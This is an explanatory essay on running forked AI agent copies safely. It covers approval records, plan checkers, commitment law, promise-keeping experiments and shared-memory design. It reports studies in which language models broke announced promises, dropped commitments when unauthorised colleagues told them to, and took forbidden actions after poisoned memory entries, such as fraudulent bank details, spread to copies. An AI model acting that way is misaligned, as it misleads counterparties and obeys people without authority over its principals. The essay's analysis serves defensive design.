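The system that Xu and colleagues propose, CapLease, keeps a permanent record of the decision itself. The record contains the exact action, an identifier for the manager's confirmation, and the number of times agents may carry out the action. For the refund, the process would be as follows:

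1. The manager confirms one refund of $600 to a named customer. The system creates a record with one use, marked "issued".
2. A asks to make the refund. In a single step that no other request can interrupt, the system changes the mark to "prepared" and derives an idempotency key from the record.
3. A sends the refund request with that key.
4. The payment service returns a receipt with the same key, and the system changes the mark to "committed".

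If B asks after step 2, the system refuses, because no use is left. B can't get around this with its new identifier or session, because the system uses neither to identify the manager's decision. If A crashes after step 2, whoever resumes the job uses the same key, so a refund that has already gone through doesn't happen again. B could take over only if the system changed the existing record to name B, or if the manager confirmed again.

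For a decision that allows *b* uses, Xu and colleagues prove that

refunds made ≤ refunds started ≤ uses issued ≤ *b*.

The limit on refunds started holds only if the wholesaler keeps the record where restoring a checkpoint can't change it, as with the lineage record. The limit on refunds made also requires the payment service to honour the key. If it doesn't, A might start the refund once but send the request twice, and the customer would receive $1,200.

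The guarantee also assumes that one decision by the manager produces one confirmation, which a fork could easily make false. If A and B each ask for approval of the same refund, the manager may mistake the second request for a reminder and approve both. The system would then record two confirmations and allow two refunds. To prevent this, the runtime would have to combine the requests before the manager sees them.

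Xu and colleagues tested agents from three model families on 282 high-risk actions with uncertain outcomes, in 10,152 runs. The agents frequently repeated their requests. Ordinary single-use tokens let repeats through when the agent obtained a new token. CapLease stopped them, and so did a simpler design that kept the same records on a server without putting the details in a token. The wholesaler could get the same protection from a carefully designed database, without adopting a new kind of token.

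### Checking a whole plan before a fork

A record of approvals can stop a second refund, but some rules apply to combinations of actions. The school that was buying one laptop wanted its agent to pay supplier L or supplier R, never both. In *When Can Agents Safely Checkpoint, Fork, Restore, and Merge?*, Zheng and colleagues, a team with the same lead author as ACRFence, present a checker for such rules. Before a fork, restore or merge takes effect, it works out whether the task can still be completed in every required way without breaking a rule. It relies on a record that the agent cannot change, which must contain four kinds of fact:

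| Fact | In the laptop purchase | Possible error without it |
|---|---|---|
| Which results the school still requires | The agent must be able to buy from L or from R | The agent drops R without permission |
| Which calls refer to the same action | The approval request in the restored plan is the one the school has already answered | The agent obtains a second approval |
| What the runtime has already authorised | One approval, and later a payment to R | The agent pays L as well |
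| Which rules govern a call in progress | A payment request arrives while the runtime is changing the plan | The runtime applies the old rules to the new plan |

The second fact explains why a log of past actions is not enough. A restored plan contains a new copy of the step "get approval". If the runtime has linked both copies to the same action, the agent receives the stored answer when it reaches the step again. The runtime can't establish this link from the wording of the request, because a school that buys two laptops may send two identical requests.

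Suppose the agent has reserved the budget and obtained the approval, and now asks for a fork to pursue both suppliers. Copy L would pay supplier L and then authorise shipment, and copy R would do the same with supplier R. Whichever copy pays first disables the other. The school's rules allow both sequences, so the checker accepts the fork. If the rules forbade the purchase from R, the checker would reject the whole fork rather than let copy L go ahead, because removing one of the two possible results would change the agent's request. Dropping a result that the school still requires needs the school's signed permission.

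Plans that are safe separately can also be unsafe together. Zheng and colleagues give the example of a company that releases software in two ways. In a normal release, the agent gets approval and then deploys. In an emergency, it deploys first and then files a report. The rules allow both sequences, but never an approval after deployment. Combining them can be unsafe when one workflow has to keep both options open and both use the same deployment step.

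If the runtime lets the agent deploy first, the agent could still be carrying out a normal release, but it would then get approval only after deployment, which the rules forbid. The checker therefore removes every sequence that begins with deployment, including the emergency release that the company requires. Since no set of rules keeps both options open, the checker rejects the workflow. The laptop fork avoids this problem because paying L and paying R are different steps, so the first payment shows which plan the agent is following. Giving each kind of release its own deployment step would probably solve the problem here too.

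An accepted fork can become unsafe while the runtime prepares it. If another call changes the record during that time, the runtime discards the checker's answer and checks again. The new rules take effect in one step, so every call comes entirely under either the old rules or the new ones.

### Proofs, tests and assumptions

Zheng and colleagues prove that their checker accepts a change exactly when the runtime can carry it out safely. When it accepts a change, it returns every safe order of steps, so it doesn't block more than necessary. They also prove that all four kinds of fact are necessary by constructing, for each kind, two cases that look identical without it but require opposite answers. The guarantee still holds after later forks, merges and restarts. Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, has verified the core of the argument for plans with a fixed order of steps. The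 more general results have only written proofs.

The tests are much more limited. The checker passed all 19, which included two kinds each of fork, restore and merge. It took at most 53 milliseconds to check the changes it accepted, which had between 2 and 128 possible results. Plans whose steps can happen in any order could take far longer, because the checker lists every order. The largest such test had 720 orders, as many as six independent steps produce. Ten steps would produce over 3.6 million. None of the tests involved a language model working on a real task.

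The model also depends on several features of the system around the agent. Someone must register the possible steps in advance and correctly identify which calls refer to the same action. A purchasing agent that improvises would have to wait for the wholesaler to approve adding each new kind of step to the plan. Remote services must recognise repeated requests or report whether an action has gone through. Every tool call must pass through the trusted runtime, just as every payment must go through a shared budget counter.

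## Deciding which copy must keep a promise

An idempotency key can stop A and B from both paying the supplier, but it doesn't ensure that either one pays. The $800 payment is due on Friday and is on both copies' task lists. To decide which copy should send it, the wholesaler must know who owes the money and who has the right to change that.

### The parts of a commitment

Researchers on multi-agent systems, in which several programs deal with one another, have a formal way to describe promises. Singh (1999), in *An ontology for commitments in multiagent systems*, defines a commitment by four things: the debtor, who owes something; the creditor, who has a claim to it; the result that the debtor must bring about; and the context, a group whose norms apply and which settles disputes between the two. Later versions leave out the context and add a condition. Singh (2019), in *Service-Oriented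 Computing*, uses the form

C(debtor, creditor, condition, result),

with "antecedent" and "consequent" as the names of the last two. According to *A First-Order Formalization of Commitments and Goals for Planning*, this means that the debtor will bring about the result if the condition holds. In the supplier's case, the condition might be that the goods arrive and the result that the supplier receives $800 by Friday. If the goods never arrive, the commitment expires. Once they do, the money is due, and the debtor either satisfies the commitment by paying or violates it by missing the deadline.

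Singh says that the result depends on what happens in the world, not on what an agent believes. If A pays on Wednesday, the commitment is over, even though B's memory still shows the debt as open.

Singh's 1999 paper lists six operations on a commitment:

| Operation | Effect | Who may perform it | Does the creditor have to agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Create | A new commitment exists | The debtor | No |
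| Discharge | The result comes about | Normally the debtor, by doing what it promised | No |
| Cancel | The debtor withdraws | The debtor, within the group's rules | Only if those rules require it |
| Release | The debtor no longer owes anything | The creditor or the context group | Yes, unless the group decides |
| Delegate | Someone else becomes the debtor | The new debtor or the group | No |
| Assign | Someone else becomes the creditor | The present creditor, if authorised, or the group | Yes, unless the group decides |

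Delegation doesn't need the creditor's agreement, even though a supplier that trusts the wholesaler might not trust whoever takes over the debt. In the 2019 version, Singh protects the creditor by keeping the first debtor ultimately responsible. Contract law generally does the same. A debtor can arrange for someone else to pay the debt, but remains responsible for it unless the creditor agrees otherwise.

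A fork is none of these six operations. It doesn't pay the supplier, so it doesn't discharge the commitment, and the supplier hasn't released anyone. Nobody has made a new promise or taken over the old one. Copying the task list only produces two records of one commitment. The wholesaler can delegate the payment to A at the moment of the fork, but then its instruction changes A's duties, not the fork itself.

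Singh also allows a debtor to be a named group whose membership changes over time. If the debtor were "the wholesaler's purchasing agents", a fork would add a member without changing the debtor. The group would still need a rule for which member must keep the promise.

### Who is party to an agent's contract

In the United States, the wholesaler owes the $800 both before and after the fork. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act is a model law that 49 of the 50 states have adopted, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout*. It defines an "electronic agent" as any automated means of starting an action or responding to records without a person's review, which is broad enough to include AI agents. Under section 14, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no person knew what the agents were doing or looked at the terms. The act treats the agent as a tool,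 and the intention needed for a contract comes from how people program and use it.

Some philosophers of contract object that nobody really agrees to such terms. In a reply to one of them, the newsletter profhoffman (2026) defends the act's approach as a useful fiction, because it settles which human has to answer for an automated transaction. The law firm FBT Gibbons points out that it can be hard to say exactly which terms the user accepted, because consent may be spread across the user's original instructions and settings, the agent's actions and the payment system's approval. This could matter if the supplier and the wholesaler disagreed about the price, but it would rarely leave doubt about which company owed it.

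A company usually can't avoid a promise by treating its software as a separate party. Air Canada tried this after its chatbot misinformed a customer, but the tribunal treated the chatbot as part of the airline's website, according to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin. By the same reasoning, the wholesaler could not get out of its promise to the supplier by saying that the promise belonged to an agent it has since deleted.

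Forking can also leave the wholesaler with more contracts than it can perform. If A sells the 100 units in stock to one buyer and B sells the same units to another, both sales probably bind the wholesaler, and it will have to break one. One rule in the act lets an individual undo an automated transaction that resulted from the individual's own error in dealing with the other side's agent. Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* (2025) discusses this rule as a possible remedy when a user's agent makes a mistake, but the ordinary law of mistake, not this rule, applies to errors by the agent itself.

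### Five rules for the $800

The wholesaler owes the supplier $800 no matter what it tells its copies, but it still needs a rule for the copies to follow. The table compares five possible rules, each considered on its own.

| Rule | The operator deletes A before it pays | Both copies pay $800 | Neither copy has the funds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each copy owes $800 | B still owes its own $800 | The supplier keeps $1,600 | The supplier has claims for $1,600 |
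| Only A owes it | Nobody has the task | B paid by mistake, so the supplier should return $800 | A defaults and B has no duty to help |
| Each copy owes $400 | The supplier receives only $400 | Each paid $400 too much | Both shares remain unpaid |
| Both owe it until one pays | B owes the full $800 | The supplier should return $800 | The supplier has one claim for $800 against both |
| Only the wholesaler owes it | The debt is unaffected, but someone must send the money | The supplier should return $800 | The wholesaler must pay from other money |

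If each copy owes the full amount, forking increases the total debt. Six copies would owe $4,800 for goods worth $800, and only $3,800 is left in the budget. In Singh's terms, an act must create each debt, and no such act took place for five of the six.

Making A alone responsible is easy to program, but A also needs enough money to keep the promise. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) proposes a system for controlling what copied agents may do. It records each agent's allocated powers and budget separately from the agent's contents. The wholesaler could use such a budget to reserve $800 of A's $2,000 for the supplier. Otherwise A might spend $1,500 on Wednesday and have only $500 left on Friday. The runtime should also block A's deletion until someone has taken over its unfinished commitments.

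The wholesaler could divide the debt equally or in proportion to the copies' budgets. If A has a budget of $2,000 and B has $1,800, a proportional split would have A owe $421.05 and B owe $378.95. Dividing the debt prevents a double payment if both copies follow the rule, but the supplier agreed to a single payment of $800. If B fails to pay its part, the invoice is overdue even though A did everything the rule required. Division suits promises that the creditor is happy to have fulfilled in parts, such as a delivery of 100 boxes that can arrive in two loads.

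Lawyers call it joint and several liability when two debtors both owe the money until one pays. The creditor can demand the whole sum from either debtor but can collect it only once. If the debtors are separate people, the one who pays can usually recover a share from the other. If they are copies A and B, the wholesaler would only have to move some budget from one to the other.

*Beyond Named Mechanisms* (Gurney, 2026) reports a simulation that includes a rule like this. Sixteen providers and sixteen exact copies of their planning software served eight customers, who posted 64 route-planning tasks. In one version, each copy became an independent supplier with its own duties. In another, the original owner licensed the copied skill to temporary workers and collected the pay. In the third, a provider and its copy formed a lineage that shared each duty. When either one finished a task, both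 had met the obligation, but only the one that did the work received payment.

All three versions produced the same routes at the same times, so the simulation shows that an operator can change who owes what without changing how the software does its work. But Gurney notes that no joint duty failed, because every task succeeded. The simulation therefore can't show how the rule would work if A crashed on Thursday. Copies in the third version also inherited standing commitments without the source's account balance. That didn't matter in the simulation because the original providers started with empty accounts, but it could leave a real copy with debts and no money.

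Joint liability has another weakness when nobody is in charge, since A and B may each wait for the other to pay. The same thing can happen if only the wholesaler owes the money, because that rule doesn't pick a copy either. But holding only the wholesaler liable matches the law and gives the supplier the best protection. A spending limit is an internal control, so both copies can reach their limits while the wholesaler still has plenty of money. The supplier faces a serious risk only if the wholesaler itself can't pay.

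The most workable arrangement combines several of the rules:

1. The wholesaler remains the debtor.
2. At the fork, the runtime gives A the task and reserves $800 of A's budget for it.
3. If the operator deletes A, or the shared record shows no payment by noon on Thursday, the runtime gives B the task and the reserved money.
4. Whichever copy pays uses the same idempotency key, in case A's payment was only delayed.
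5. If neither copy can pay, the runtime alerts a person at the wholesaler while there is still time to pay by Friday.

### Secrecy, exclusivity and promises made to the agent

Suppose the source agent also promised the supplier to keep its price list confidential. Both copies remember the prices, so a rule that made only A responsible would leave B free to disclose them. The duty can't be divided between the copies either, so each must owe all of it, although that rule makes no sense for the $800. B still owes it if A is deleted, and the wholesaler also has to protect any checkpoint that contains the list.

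Exclusivity promises work similarly. If the source agent promised to buy all its packaging from one supplier until December, a single order by B from a competitor breaks the promise, even if A has kept it. The wholesaler can enforce the promise by blocking other packaging suppliers in the credentials of both copies and any later ones.

An operator can sort most promises by asking whether one copy's action is enough to keep or break them. One payment settles the $800, so one copy should act and the other should be ready to take over. Every copy has to keep the secret, because a single disclosure would break that promise. If the source agent promised a total, such as ordering at least 500 units this month, A and B need a shared count, because 250 from each would be enough but neither can tell this from its own orders.

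The source agent may also have received a promise. Suppose the supplier agreed to hold 50 units for it until Thursday. After the fork, each copy may expect 50 units, but the supplier promised only 50 in total. In Singh's terms, giving the claim to a particular copy is an assignment, which the current creditor must be authorised to make. The legal creditor is the wholesaler, so it can decide which copy may collect the goods, then tell the supplier.

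The wholesaler must also decide which copy may release the supplier from its promise. Otherwise A, which has found the goods elsewhere, might tell the supplier that it no longer needs the 50 units, although B has already resold them. The supplier would have good reason to believe A, because A has the full history of the agreement. To prevent this, the wholesaler could require both copies to ask the runtime before releasing anyone from a promise.

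### How the law divides a company

Company law has a similar problem when one company splits into two. The resulting companies share a past, and the law must decide which of them owes the old company's debts. It usually requires a written plan that assigns each asset and debt to one of them, with a default rule for anything the plan omits.

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2017/1132* sets rules for dividing public limited companies. In a full division, the old company transfers everything to two or more recipient companies and ceases to exist. If the division plan doesn't make clear who gets an asset, the recipients share it in proportion to the net assets each received. If the plan leaves out a debt, the recipients are jointly and severally liable for it, though each member state may limit a recipient's liability to the net assets that recipient received.

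Under the directive, if the plan assigns a debt to a company that doesn't pay it, the other recipients are liable too. A member state can again cap each recipient's liability at the net assets it received. Suppose A and B were companies and the plan gave A the $800 debt. If A couldn't pay and B had received $300 in net assets, the supplier might recover only $300 from B. A state need not make the other recipients liable if a court supervises the division and a majority of creditors, holding three-quarters of the debt by value, agree to give up this protection.

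Delaware's law on dividing limited liability companies favours the company more. Under the Delaware Code's *Division of a limited liability company* (2024), the company to which the plan assigns a debt must pay it, and the other companies are liable only if a court finds that the division was a fraudulent transfer, which broadly means one that unlawfully puts assets out of creditors' reach. All the companies are jointly and severally liable for debts that the plan omits, as in the EU.

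| | EU directive | Delaware |
|---|---|---|
| The plan gives the debt to A, which can't pay | B is liable, possibly up to a cap | B is not liable unless there was a fraudulent transfer |
| The plan omits the debt | Both are liable, possibly up to a cap | Both are liable |
| What creditors can find out | The companies publish the plan at least a month before the shareholders vote | A creditor can ask which company has its claim |

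A creditor may not know to ask which company has its claim, because the Delaware plan is an internal document and the company doesn't have to notify creditors before or after the division (Donhauser, 2018, *Delaware Law Amended to Allow Limited Liability Companies to Divide Assets*). The company must, however, name a contact who keeps the plan for six years. If a creditor writes to this contact, the contact must tell it within 30 days which company has its claim.

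Delaware also doesn't treat the division as a transfer. The law firm Shearman & Sterling (2018) notes that a company can therefore divide to get around a contract that forbids it to transfer its rights or duties, although some contracts signed before August 2018 are exempt. The other party may then be dealing with a company it never agreed to deal with.

### The Texas two-step

Some companies have used division to separate their debts from the money that could pay them. In the Texas two-step, a company divides under a Texas law that, like Delaware's, lets it choose which successor receives which debts. One successor gets the profitable business. The other gets the lawsuits and then files for bankruptcy, which pauses the lawsuits while the business continues outside bankruptcy.

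Johnson & Johnson tried this in October 2021. Tens of thousands of people had sued over its talc-based baby powder, most claiming that it had caused cancer. The subsidiary that faced the claims split into two new companies. LTL Management received the talc liabilities, and the other company received the consumer business. LTL filed for bankruptcy two days later.

Johnson & Johnson and the new consumer company had agreed to fund LTL's talc costs up to the value of the consumer business, about $61.5 billion. This made it harder to argue that the division had cheated the claimants, but it also led the federal appeals court for the Third Circuit to order the bankruptcy case dismissed in January 2023. The court found that LTL, with so much money available, was not in financial distress. LTL filed again in April with a weaker funding agreement, and a bankruptcy judge dismissed that case in July.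 Another subsidiary, Red River Talc, made a third attempt in Texas, and a judge rejected it in March 2025.

The appeals court decided whether LTL belonged in bankruptcy, not whether the division was valid, but the case shows why a creditor needs to check where the money went as well as where the plan put the debt. An operator could set up a small version of the two-step by giving A the $800 debt and no budget, and B the remaining $3,800 and no debts. A would then truthfully report that it couldn't pay.

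The trick would fail against the supplier because A and B are not companies. They own nothing and the supplier can't sue them, but it can sue the wholesaler, which still has all its assets. The analogy with company division therefore fails here, to the supplier's benefit. The wholesaler could make the analogy hold by running A through a separate subsidiary with no money, but then the subsidiary, rather than the fork, would shield the assets, and company law would already apply to it.

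The analogy also fails because dividing a company splits its assets, while forking an agent duplicates much of what it has. Only one successor company can own a particular warehouse, but both copies of the agent retain the supplier's secret prices. Companies also divide rarely and formally, while an operator may fork an agent many times in an afternoon and delete most of the copies by evening. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) observes that an agent can now create further agents with no registration and no record of the legal authority under which each acts.

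The default rules are still worth borrowing. A runtime could require a plan for each fork and assign any promise the plan omits to both copies until one performs it. If the plan assigns a promise to A and A fails to perform it, B should do so, as under the EU directive. The lineage record could store the plan, and a named person at the wholesaler could answer the supplier's questions, as a division contact does under Delaware law.

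### Whether language models keep their promises

All of this assumes that a copy will act on a promise in its task list. Recent experiments suggest that this is far from certain, although none of them involved forked agents.

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, tested nine models in six games where each player announces a move and then privately chooses one. On average, the models departed from their announcements in 56.6 per cent of scenarios, and in most of these cases their written reasoning showed no awareness that they were breaking a promise. However, the researchers had assigned the announcements and told the models nothing that made those announcements binding. Each game also lasted only one round, so a model had no reputation to lose. These conditions differ from those of a purchasing agent that owes money for goods.

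*When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a later study with ten-round games, found that some models treated announcements as binding while others treated them as mere talk. The same model could be completely honest in one game and break nearly every announcement in another. If A and B ran on different models, the operator couldn't assume that both would take the supplier's debt equally seriously.

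An agent may also promise something it cannot do. *Empty Commitments* (2026) examines whether models that make promises know what their deployment lets them do. A fork can create this problem after the promise is made, for example if the source agent promised to pay on Friday and the operator then starts a copy without access to the bank.

*Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (Wei, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment closest to the wholesaler's situation. An assistant in a company chat promises a colleague, Alice, to do something once a condition holds, such as book a room when the agenda is final. Later someone cancels the request. The assistant should drop the promise if that person is Alice or someone she has authorised, and otherwise keep it. Wei and colleagues tested six models on 1,080 such episodes.

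Smaller models often carried out a promised action after a valid cancellation. Qwen3.5-9B acknowledged Alice's message but still carried out the action in 69 per cent of runs. Larger models tended to make the opposite mistake. Without a policy on who could cancel, Qwen3.8-27B dropped the promise in 89 per cent of runs when a colleague without authority told it to, and gpt-6.1-sol did so in 83 per cent. Some promises lapsed when nobody had cancelled them, in 8 to 64 per cent of runs depending on the model, partly because one type of request lacked information the assistant needed.

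A one-paragraph policy largely stopped the larger models from obeying unauthorised cancellations, but it didn't stop the smaller ones from acting on promises that Alice had cancelled. Preventing that required a record of whether the promise was still open. When the assistant kept this record in its own ledger, Qwen3.5-9B's rate of acting on cancelled promises fell from 67 to 6 per cent. Without the policy, though, the models also recorded unauthorised cancellations as valid. With both the policy and the ledger, gpt-6-luna handled 83 per cent of episodes correctly, compared with 49 per cent with the policy alone.

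These were scripted conversations with a single agent, but a fork makes both mistakes easier to make. Chopra and Singh (2009) point out in *Multiagent Commitment Alignment* that agents which observe different events can disagree about which commitments exist. If the supplier tells A on Wednesday that it will waive the $800, B may still pay on Friday because it hasn't seen the message. If A tells B not to pay, B has only a second-hand report. Given such a report and no policy, four of the six models that Wei and colleagues tested asked the creditor in at most 10 per cent of runs. The wholesaler can avoid relying on B's judgement by having the runtime record the supplier's own message in a ledger that both copies must check before they pay.

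## Deciding what each copy should remember

A shared ledger keeps A and B in agreement about which promises are open, but the source agent's memory also holds prices, conversations, plans and secrets. The wholesaler can let both copies keep all of this or give each only what it needs for its afternoon's work. The choice affects running costs, what a faulty copy can leak, and how hard it will be to combine their records later.

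### Four ways to divide a memory

| Method | Cost | Risk to confidentiality | Effect on later merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full copy | Quick to make, but the model rereads the whole history at every step | Every copy holds every secret | Easier, because the operator can compare both copies with the noon state |
| Filtered copy | Someone must choose the entries | Lower, if the filter catches every mention of a secret | The operator must record what it left out, or a gap may look like a deletion |
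| Summary | One extra model call, then little to reread | A summary can repeat a secret without naming its source | Harder, because its sentences don't match single entries |
| Shared store | Nothing to copy, but both copies depend on the store | Depends on a permission check at every read | Little to merge, but the copies can overwrite each other at once |

Much of the history that agents reread is irrelevant to their current step. *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (2026) used a language model to label which earlier steps each later step depended on, then replayed recorded tasks without the unrelated history. This reduced the input text by 8 per cent in the shortest tasks and 33 per cent in the longest. Caching makes repeated history cheaper, and *Recursive Agent Harnesses* (2026) cites earlier work in which caching cut costs by up to 80 per cent.

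*RobotUse* (2026) compares a robot-control system whose subagents return short reports with a single agent that keeps everything in one conversation. Over 120 trials each, the single agent used 4.9 times as much text and succeeded in 40.8 per cent of trials, compared with 45.0 per cent for the system with subagents. That difference is only about five trials, so there is much stronger evidence that subagents reduce the amount of text than that they improve the success rate.

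Old history can also mislead a copy. In *The Delegation Danger Band*, Hu and Ramachandran (2026) gave subagents tasks they could solve from the evidence provided, such as adding up transactions. Some subagents started fresh with only this evidence, and others also received their parent's correct conclusion. To imitate a full copy, a third group received that conclusion and up to 32 repetitions of an earlier one that the parent had since corrected. Four small Qwen3 models averaged 94.8 per cent correct with the correct conclusion alone, 73.7 per cent with the 32 repetitions added, and 71.5 per cent with a fresh start.

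The second-smallest model did 19 points worse with the full history than with a fresh start, while the two largest did better with the full history because they could compare the old conclusion with the new one. When Hu and Ramachandran removed the correct conclusion and left the outdated one, all four models followed the outdated one in 69 to 97 per cent of cases. A careless filter can do more harm than a full copy. If the purchasing agent noted at 10:00 that one supplier was cheapest and corrected itself at 11:00, the filter must not keep the first note without the second. The experiment also supplied exactly the right notes, and a real filter would not always select them.

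With a shared store, nobody has to choose in advance what each copy should remember, but the store must control who reads what. In *MAP-Graph*, Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026) ran agents with different kinds of memory on 2,700 synthetic tasks. On tasks without a trap, agents with one shared store succeeded in 88.8 per cent of cases, and agents with separate stores in 86.0 per cent. In the privacy tests, the shared store failed to protect private information in 20.9 per cent of cases, compared with 18.0 per cent for separate stores. These differences are small and come from a single run.

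Wang and colleagues' system checks whether an agent has permission before letting it read an entry. When they switched this check off, every recorded attempt to read a forbidden entry succeeded. Task success also rose from 95.0 to 96.0 per cent, so a company that measured only completed tasks would have counted the change as an improvement.

A memory service can also check permissions for one way of retrieving entries but not for another. Margalit, Cohen-Inger and colleagues (2026) tested their own commercial memory service, MemClaw, in *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems*. An agent that was only allowed to read its own group's entries could fetch another group's entry by its identifier, because the service checked only which customer the agent belonged to. After a repair the next day, the service blocked all 36 such attempts.

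### Copying a memory and sharing a reference to it

A copy of a memory duplicates its content, while a reference only tells the agent where to find it. Suppose the notes give the price of a box as $8 at noon, and A learns at 2:00 that it has risen to $9. If B has its own copy, it still reads $8. If both hold a reference to one entry and A updates it, B reads $9 the next time it looks. *When Child Inherits* (Cai, Zhang and Hei, 2026) treats the outdated copy as a security problem, since a parent's later corrections may never reach an agent it has already started.

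*EffGen* (2026), a framework for agents that run on small models, has a setting called "inherit_memory" that gives a subagent the same memory object as its parent, not the copy a programmer might expect. Each agent can therefore change what the other reads. With the setting off, the subagent gets its own new memory.

A reference also lets the store block later reads if the wholesaler withdraws B's permission. But once B has read an entry, the text is in B's context, where the store can't correct or remove it.

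If each agent has its own copy of the memory, what the agents learn still has to be combined later. *Git Context Controller* (2025) lets an agent explore an alternative on a separate branch of its memory and merge the branch later. When several agents share memories in *L3M*, only a person can publish one agent's changes for the others.

The wholesaler can combine the two methods. The agents could share the stock record, the budget and the ledger of promises, and each could also have its own copy of the morning's conversations. If B won't deal with the supplier whose price list is confidential, the wholesaler could leave that list out of B's copy.

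### What "I promised the supplier $800" means in each copy

A's and B's contexts both contain the sentence "I promised the supplier $800". The source agent wrote it about itself, but A and B can't both be the source agent.

The philosopher Sydney Shoemaker's concept of quasi-memory, introduced in 1970, is useful for such cases. A quasi-memory is an apparent memory of an experience that someone really had, caused by that experience in the right way, much as an ordinary memory is. The person who has it need not be the person who had the experience. Parfit used the concept to describe what both patients have after fission without first deciding whether either is the original person. The concept also helps theories that define identity by memory avoid circularity. In Parfit's later example, surgeons copy some of Paul's memory traces into Jane's brain, and she seems to remember Venice, where she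 has never been. She would be wrong to conclude that she had visited it, but she has good reason to think that somebody did.

The same reasoning applies to recorded actions, even if an agent has no experiences. As a quasi-memory, the sentence in B's context means that an agent whose records B inherited promised the supplier $800. The sentence is good evidence of this if the source agent wrote it because that agent had made the promise, and the runtime copied it accurately. But the sentence doesn't determine which copy must pay. A should pay because the wholesaler gave A that task at the fork. B's equally clear record of the promise doesn't oblige B to pay too.

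The copies are not independent witnesses, because both rely on the same entry. If the supplier claims that the price was $900, A and B will both report $800, but if the source agent wrote down the wrong figure, both will repeat the error.

### What a memory entry should record

The runtime can make this way of reading an entry explicit by storing where the entry came from. Wang and colleagues record each entry's owner, who may see it, and which sources and earlier entries it draws on. Ouyang and Hou (2026), in *MemLineage*, also record the time and add a digital signature that covers every field. Neither format has a dedicated field for forks, so the wholesaler would need to add one:

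| Field | The promise | A later refund |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Promised the supplier $800 by Friday | Refunded $600 to a customer |
| Author | buyer-17 | buyer-41 |
| Time written | 10:42 | 13:05 |
| Source | Message sent to the supplier | Receipt from the payment service |
| Position | Before the noon fork | After the noon fork, in A's branch |

The content leaves out "I". When an agent reads an entry, the runtime compares the author and position with the lineage record and adds the right subject:

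- If the reader wrote the entry after the fork, the runtime writes "you".
- If the entry dates from before the fork and the reader descends from its author, the runtime writes "your source agent".
- Otherwise it writes "another agent" and gives the identifier.

If A and B share a store, B might otherwise find "I refunded $600" and report A's refund as its own. With these labels, B reads that another agent, buyer-41, made the refund. The position matters most if A keeps the old identifier, because both entries would then list buyer-17 as their author, although B could inherit only the first.

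The runtime, not the agent, has to fill in these fields, as with the lineage record. The time and position refer to the writing of the entry. If A writes a note at 2:00 about an 11:00 phone call, the note belongs to A's branch, and its source field should point to the record of the call.

A memory service can reliably preserve records of who wrote each entry and which earlier entry it came from. Margalit and colleagues stored 50 chains of four entries, each derived from the one before, and recovered every chain with the correct authors. But their test program supplied the links between entries, so the result doesn't show that working agents would record them correctly. It also doesn't show that a language model will respect these labels when it reads them.

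### How a false memory reaches every copy

Suppose the source agent receives a fraudulent email at 11:00 with new bank details for a supplier and saves them in a note. A full copy at noon gives both A and B the false details. If A forks again at 2:00, three agents will be ready to pay the fraudster. Each could "confirm" the details to the others, even though all three got them from the same email. The note also gives the copies a false quasi-memory, because they seem to remember a change of bank account that never happened.

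Summaries make the error harder to trace. If A writes a supplier profile that includes the new details, the profile carries A's genuine signature and may not mention the email. Ouyang and Hou tested this way of hiding a source in scripted attacks. Signatures alone stopped one of three kinds of attack, while a system that also tracked what each entry came from stopped all three. That system estimates how strongly each entry influenced the next and ignores links below a threshold. In a simulation where the estimates weakened at every step, a threshold that worked after one rewriting was too high after five. The check could therefore miss an error that an agent inherits through summaries of summaries.

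*Agent libOS* takes a more cautious approach. When a process combines several pieces of data, the result gets the lowest trust level and the highest secrecy level among them, even if the model seems not to have used some of them. These labels stay attached when one process passes data to another. The runtime also records which memory entries it included in each call to the model. That record would help the wholesaler find the decisions that the false details could have affected.

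In Wang and colleagues' tests with poisoned information, agents took forbidden actions in 36.4 per cent of cases when the system checked only each entry's own labels, and in none when it also traced the entry's ancestors. However, agents with no stored memory failed in 33.6 per cent of these tests, so the bad information must also have reached agents by other routes. Removing the full system's final check before an action raised its failure rate from zero to 34.9 per cent. The wholesaler should therefore check the origin of bank details just before a payment, as well as when an agent retrieves them.

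### Deleting a memory and everything derived from it

Deleting the fraudulent email leaves the saved details, A's profile and B's copy of the notes in place. *MEMOREPAIR* (Zhao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) measured this problem in six memory systems by deleting or correcting an entry, or changing a tool it relied on. Between 69.8 and 94.3 per cent of the affected entries remained available, depending on the system and the change. The paper's own method withdraws every entry derived from the bad one, then tries to rebuild the useful ones from sound sources. It left none of the affected entries in use, but the design guarantees this if the record of which entries came from which is complete. Rebuilding was less successful, restoring 22.4 per cent of the repairable entries after deletions in one collection of tasks and 5.1 per cent in another.

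Withdrawal is enough for false information, and the wholesaler may want to keep the withdrawn entries for investigators. But private information may have to become unreadable everywhere, including in backups. *Forget the Lineage* (Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane, 2026) found that mem0, an open-source memory program, writes the old text into a separate history table when a user deletes a memory. *L3M* has a similar problem, since rewinding an agent hides later messages from the model but keeps them in the log.

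Ameur and colleagues propose encrypting each entry so that its key depends on the keys of the entries it came from:

*k* = H(*k₁*, …, *kₘ*, *r*).

Here *k₁* to *kₘ* are the parents' keys, *r* is a value computed for this entry alone from a master key, and H is a function that nobody can feasibly reverse. To delete an original message, the system alters the master key so that it can never produce that message's key again. All the message's descendants then become unreadable, even in a forgotten backup, without the system having to find them.

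The team had a language model write memories of conversations that contained planted secrets, then deleted the messages with the secrets. An attacker with all the files and current keys recovered 70 of 71 secrets after ordinary deletion, 67 when each entry had an independent key, and none with the linked keys.

The method also destroys harmless memories, because it counts everything in the model's context as a parent of whatever the model writes. If a user deletes a random share *p* of messages, a memory with *f* source messages becomes unreadable with a probability of about

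1 − (1 − *p*)*ᶠ*.

Deleting 1 per cent of messages would therefore destroy about 4 per cent of memories with four sources and 63 per cent of those with a hundred. In the experiment, the losses were 3.8 per cent when the model processed four messages at a time and 73.0 per cent when it summarised whole sessions. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (2026) likewise recommends including summaries in a model's context selectively, so that one deletion affects fewer later messages.

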